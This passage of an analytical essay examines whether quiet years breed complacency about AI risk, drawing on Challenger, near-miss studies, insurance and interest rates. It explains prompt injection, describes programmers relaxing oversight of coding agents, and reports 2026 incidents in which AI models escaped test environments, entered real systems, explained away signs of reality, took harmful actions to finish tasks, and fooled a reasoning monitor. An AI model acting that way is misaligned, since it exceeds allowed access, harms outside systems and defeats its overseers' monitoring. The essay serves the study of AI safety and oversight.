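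The same rule applies to optimists. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that someone who now puts the chance of AI doom at 1% should see a less than 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 10%. People who dismiss the danger should therefore be very confident that nothing in the coming years will worry them. AI is changing so quickly that few people have good grounds for that much confidence.

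Saying in advance which observations would matter is useful, and Cotra and Narayanan do this better than most. Narayanan thinks AI must learn many jobs slowly, by doing them inside real organisations. He says it would count against this view if skills learned in games and simulations carried over to messy real tasks, or if a small team built an agent that could reliably plan a wedding, even if the agent was slow and expensive. He would also change his mind substantially if AI companies began letting their own systems lead teams, buy supplies and move large sums of money.

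To assess misuse risk, Narayanan would look at whether attackers gain more than defenders as models improve. Researchers could measure this by setting automated attackers against automated defenders each year. Cotra proposed a harder case, a trial in which AI taught high-school students to make smallpox. Narayanan would prefer to control the materials, but he accepted that such a result might justify some form of pause if it would keep the ability from attackers.

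The same measurements could reassure pessimists if skills kept failing to transfer, defenders kept their lead, or companies' internal records showed people still making the important decisions. Evidence about AI systems' motives is harder to get. The most useful evidence would be systems passing up a real opportunity to gain power when they did not know anyone was watching. Methods for reading a model's internal workings could also help because they don't depend on its behaviour, but they would have to be reliable enough to find harmful goals that researchers had planted.

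### Forgotten and unprecedented disasters

Disaster myopia begins with a disaster that people later forget. AI has had no catastrophe, so its optimists can't have forgotten one. If they are making a mistake, it is closer to that of the mortgage analysts of 2005, who thought a national fall in house prices was very unlikely because their data contained none. Investors in the new mortgage securities likewise trusted a design that had never been through such a fall.

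Records of a danger remain after people forget it. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone could check his sums against the records. Reinhart and Rogoff similarly compiled two centuries of data on banking crises, which a banker who remembers only the past twenty years can use to correct his view of the risk. Nobody has records like these against which to check an estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity.

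Without such records, an estimate of the yearly risk depends almost entirely on the starting assumption. Someone who starts with a Beta(1, 1) distribution, the equivalent of one disaster and one quiet year, puts the yearly risk at 50% in 2022 and at 17% after four quiet years. Someone who starts with Beta(1, 99) lowers their estimate from 1% to 0.96% over the same period. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same evidence, but their final estimates differ by a factor of 17.

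People therefore look to the record of other technologies. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, takes comfort from the way technology has made lives better, and Barnett and colleagues do the same with cars and electricity. This history is evidence for a low starting estimate of the risk. But if there have been 25 comparable technologies and none caused a global catastrophe, the formula for quiet years still can't rule out an 11% chance that the next one will. Pessimists also deny that the comparison is fair, because AI, unlike a car, could make its own plans.

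The availability heuristic could distort people's judgment of AI disasters in either direction. They might neglect the risk because nobody can recall such a disaster, or overestimate it because films and novels have supplied vivid pictures of machines turning on their makers. Reminders of the last catastrophe can't correct the error, because there hasn't been one. The nearest substitute is a reverse stress test, which doesn't need a past example.

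## Has a quiet record made AI developers and governments less careful?

Four years without a major AI disaster are weak evidence about the danger, but they could still change how people behave. Banks responded to calm periods by lending more and holding less capital. If the same happened with AI, developers would test less, users would check less of what AI systems do, and governments would drop their rules.

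### How NASA came to accept a fault

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for how an organisation comes to accept departures from its own safety standards when nothing bad follows. She developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off in January 1986, killing all seven crew. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers had advised against launching below 53°F because cold might damage the O-rings, rubber seals that keep hot gas inside the booster rockets. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

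Vaughan found that NASA had followed its procedures, though she had expected to find managers who had broken the rules to meet a schedule. Several earlier flights had come back with eroded O-rings, but a backup seal had held each time, so NASA waived its requirements for the seals, according to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the erosion caused so little alarm. After a flight with damage, the next often had less, which suggested that engineers had solved the problem. When damage was unusually bad, the circumstances seemed too odd to recur. Eventually erosion became so common that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted.

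Funding pressure and the way NASA was organised made this worse. NASA had to keep to its schedule to secure funding from Congress. It stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not to study an ambiguous danger fully. Its safety staff depended on the project's engineers for information and on NASA for their budget.

Forgetting played no part in the first accident, because everyone at NASA knew about the erosion, but it might have played a part in the second. In 2003, 17 years after Challenger, foam struck the shuttle Columbia, and another seven people died. Foam had been falling off for years, and NASA had come to accept that too. Vaughan writes that people usually blame such a relapse on laxity and forgetting, but that nobody can know how far this was true of NASA. She gives more weight to NASA's failure to fully carry out reforms. After Challenger, a presidential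 commission had called for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority, but the office NASA created lacked that authority.

Before the Challenger disaster, the space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. It flew 135 missions in total and lost two crews. At that rate, 24 safe flights in a row would happen about 70% of the time.

### Programmers who stop checking

In his December 2025 essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. He argued that companies let agents take important actions even though the agents' output is unreliable, and that they reduce human oversight because nothing goes wrong most of the time. He wrote that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" (quoted in Willison 2025).

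One danger he had in mind was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and an AI agent that reads them carries them out. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term, wondered whether anyone would care before such an attack caused a loss big enough to make headlines.

Willison's own habits are some of the most direct evidence that people relax when nothing goes wrong. Willison (2026) admitted in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* that he gave coding agents almost unlimited access to his computer, and thought "oh, it's fine" each time they did no damage. By May he no longer reviewed every line of code that agents wrote, even for software that other people would rely on. Willison (2026) recognised an element of normalization of deviance in this in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*.

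But he also said that the agents had become more reliable, which is a good reason to check less. An example with invented numbers shows when greater reliability justifies stopping. Reviewing a change to a program takes $20 of a programmer's time, and a fault that slips through costs $5,000, so a review is worth doing if the chance of a fault is above 0.4%. A programmer who starts with an estimate of 1%, and gives that estimate as much weight as evidence from 100 changes, will lower it to 0.33% after 200 faultless changes and can sensibly stop. Now suppose that one fault in a hundred leaks customers' data and costs $5 million. The average fault then costs about $55,000, and the programmer should keep reviewing for about 2,650 faultless changes. Experience of ordinary faults is a poor guide to when to stop, because the rare, expensive fault accounts for most of the cost. A programmer who has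 stopped reviewing will also no longer notice faults that do no immediate harm.

The comparison with NASA is imperfect because NASA had a written standard for its seals and moved away from it step by step, whereas AI developers have never had a settled standard for how much freedom to give an agent. A company that gives an agent too much freedom may therefore have had a small safety margin from the start, rather than gradually reducing a large one.

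Willison had also predicted every six months that a major prompt-injection attack was coming, and he conceded in January that it kept not happening. Repeated false alarms seem to have less effect than one might expect on whether people heed the next warning. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina fled the first, which missed them, but this had little influence on whether they left for the second.

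### What the incidents of 2026 revealed

In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic published a detailed account of four such cases. It had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in a partner's test environment had left them connected.

Anthropic didn't notice the incidents when they happened. It searched its records in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. The earliest case Anthropic found then was from April (Willison, 2026), and in August it found one from January. For about seven months, the company's record looked cleaner than it was because nobody had searched it.

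Anthropic's first assessment, in July, was fairly reassuring. Forkast quoted the company as calling the events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test setup was more at fault than the models' conduct. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic also said its normal safeguards, which it had switched off for the tests, would have blocked the behaviour.

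In September Anthropic changed its mind and concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real, and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. In the worst case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, researchers replayed parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic regretted having relied on what the models had said they believed. But it also found that the models had pursued only the task they were given, and that none had tried to hide what it did.

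Anthropic paused some tests and some training. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it then added monitors that block attempts to leave a test environment as they happen, and asked its partners to check before each test that the environment was sealed. It also arranged for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently. In a simulated version of one test, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic warned that simulated results may not carry over to real systems.

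Anthropic's record resembles NASA's in some ways. Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier reports on its models, and it had relied largely on a single layer of defence for outside tests. Human reviewers had also dismissed some warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. But a company that had grown careless during a quiet period would not have acted as Anthropic did earlier in the year, before it knew of any of these incidents. In February it threw away three days of training after a model showed signs of cheating. In April it paused changes to its training tasks for about a month to repair them, and it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

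Growth explains the gap better than complacency does. By April, Anthropic had decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and its staff were producing training tasks faster than they could vet them. The July search of 141,006 test runs found six that had entered real systems, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that ran 1,000 such tests a year would wait, on average, more than two decades for an incident. Safety margins can therefore shrink as testing grows, even if each test is run as carefully as before, much as Minsky's firms became fragile without forgetting anything.

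### Why a near miss can warn or reassure

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which only luck prevented failure. Both groups rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one. In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss chose riskier options than people who didn't. They felt safer, even if they didn't necessarily think a failure had become less likely.

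A near miss can make people more or less careful, depending on how they see it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested this with decisions about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur took more risk afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

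Anthropic's two accounts are close to an example of each. In July the company stressed that its usual safeguards would have worked, which encourages readers to think the system is sound. In September it stressed that its tests before release had given no warning. It had also found that one kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing was real.

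*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found the same pattern outside the laboratory, among American carriers from 1990 to 2007. The airlines improved after accidents, whether their own or other airlines', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that looked harmless. AI companies may well do worse, since Madsen told The Daily Universe (*BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, 2016) that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry.

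People become more cautious after suffering a disaster than after seeing one strike someone else. Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022), in *The day after the disaster*, pooled seven experiments in which 841 students repeatedly chose a house in one of three simulated villages. One village was safe. In the second, a disaster damaged most of the houses once in 100 rounds, and in the third, a disaster damaged a few houses once in ten. Students lost points when disaster struck their house. Those whose neighbours' houses were hit became slightly more cautious, and those whose own house was hit became much more so. Students also reacted more strongly to the rare large disasters than to the frequent small ones, although the risk to any one house was the same. If companies and governments behave similarly, a series of small AI incidents at other firms will increase their caution less than a single large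 one would.

Some developers now publish their near misses. OpenAI released six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models under a new framework, which Willison describes, and Anthropic has promised regular reports too. The near-miss research suggests that such reports will encourage caution only if they explain how much worse each event could have been.

### Action without a catastrophe

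Governments loosened some AI rules during the quiet years. In January 2025 President Trump revoked an order that had made developers of the most powerful models share their safety-test results with the government. That November the European Commission proposed delaying the EU's rules for high-risk AI by up to 16 months. Trump's party had promised the repeal in its election platform, saying the order held back innovation. The Commission pointed out that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. The lack of a disaster may have made both steps easier, but it was not the stated reason for either.

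Other steps were more cautious, and a theory in which people act only after a shock has trouble explaining them. The EU proposed its AI law in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. In September leading AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments with President Trump. In November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In an AP-NORC poll published that October, most American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

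These steps had different causes. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview three months before it knew of any break-in by its models, so a new ability prompted that decision. It made its August changes in response to incidents. Burnham was mainly worried about a possible future in which AI improves itself without human direction. The American commitments are the hardest to explain, because they followed the summer's incidents, rapid progress in AI and months of political argument.

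Answering a poll requires no sacrifice, and a company can abandon a voluntary commitment. A developer gives up sales when it restricts a model, so a restriction is better evidence that the developer took the danger seriously.

### Whether anyone charges for the risk

Insurers have to price a risk or refuse to cover it. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle a $400 million loss at one company, but not a faulty AI agent that caused 10,000 losses at once.

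AIG was less cautious before 2008, when it sold cheap protection against mortgage losses that all came at once. Its caution about AI is evidence against a general blindness to AI risk. However, an insurer can exclude a risk without estimating it, and most of these policies concern lawsuits and costly errors, not catastrophes. Some insurers at Lloyd's of London had also begun to sell cover for chatbot mistakes.

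Developers do not necessarily become more careful when insurers refuse to cover them. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1% yearly chance of causing $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year, but the owners can lose only the $1 billion, so their expected loss is $10 million a year. An insurer offering full cover would charge at least $50 million a year, and less if the company became safer. Without that premium, the owners have much less reason to spend money on safety, as bank shareholders did when creditors stood to bear the largest losses.

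The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish looked for the risk in interest rates, in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. People who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have little reason to save, so lenders will demand a higher rate. In a simple version of the standard model, the interest rate after inflation is roughly

ρ + γg + p

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption, and p is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 8%, and so would growth of 7%.

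In 2025, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded only about 2.5%, so investors as a group were not expecting extinction or explosive economic growth in the near future. But a yearly extinction risk of 0.2% would add only 0.2 percentage points to the yield, too little to distinguish from ordinary movements in bond prices. Fear of a disaster that most people would survive could even lower rates, because people would save more to prepare for it. Bank shareholders also failed to price in the danger during past credit booms, so low rates are better evidence of what investors believe than of how large the risk is.

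### Which parts of the financial mechanism carry over

An AI developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, just as careful banks lost borrowers to careless ones. Anthropic said in August that the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace. A leading company has an obvious interest in slowing its rivals, but a careful company that would lose customers by slowing down alone would make the same request. Customers do reward some kinds of safety, because a product that often fails hurts them directly. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

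AI developers also have short horizons, like bankers who collected bonuses every year. They release new models every few months, so they gain from speed immediately, while the harm from a skipped test may come much later.

Exposure also grows with success in both industries, but it is harder to measure in AI. People give AI agents more access as the agents prove useful. A bank supervisor can compare a bank's loans with its capital, but there is no equivalent measure of how much damage the AI agents now in use could do.

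Debt has no close counterpart in AI. An indebted bank's forced sales hurt other banks, but one faulty AI model doesn't make other companies' models fail. The nearest equivalent is a scenario that worries insurers, where thousands of businesses rely on the same model and suffer from the same fault on the same day. Those businesses can switch the model off, whereas a bank can't cancel its debts. AI companies' borrowing could contribute to a crash, but that would be a financial crisis, not a failure of AI safety.

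AI also has no history of repeated crises for people to forget. Normalization of deviance therefore fits AI better than disaster myopia, because it requires only small faults that do no serious harm. Researchers could test for it without waiting for a disaster. They could record how much of an agent's work people check and how much access they give the agent, then see whether people relax their oversight faster than the agent's measured error rate falls.
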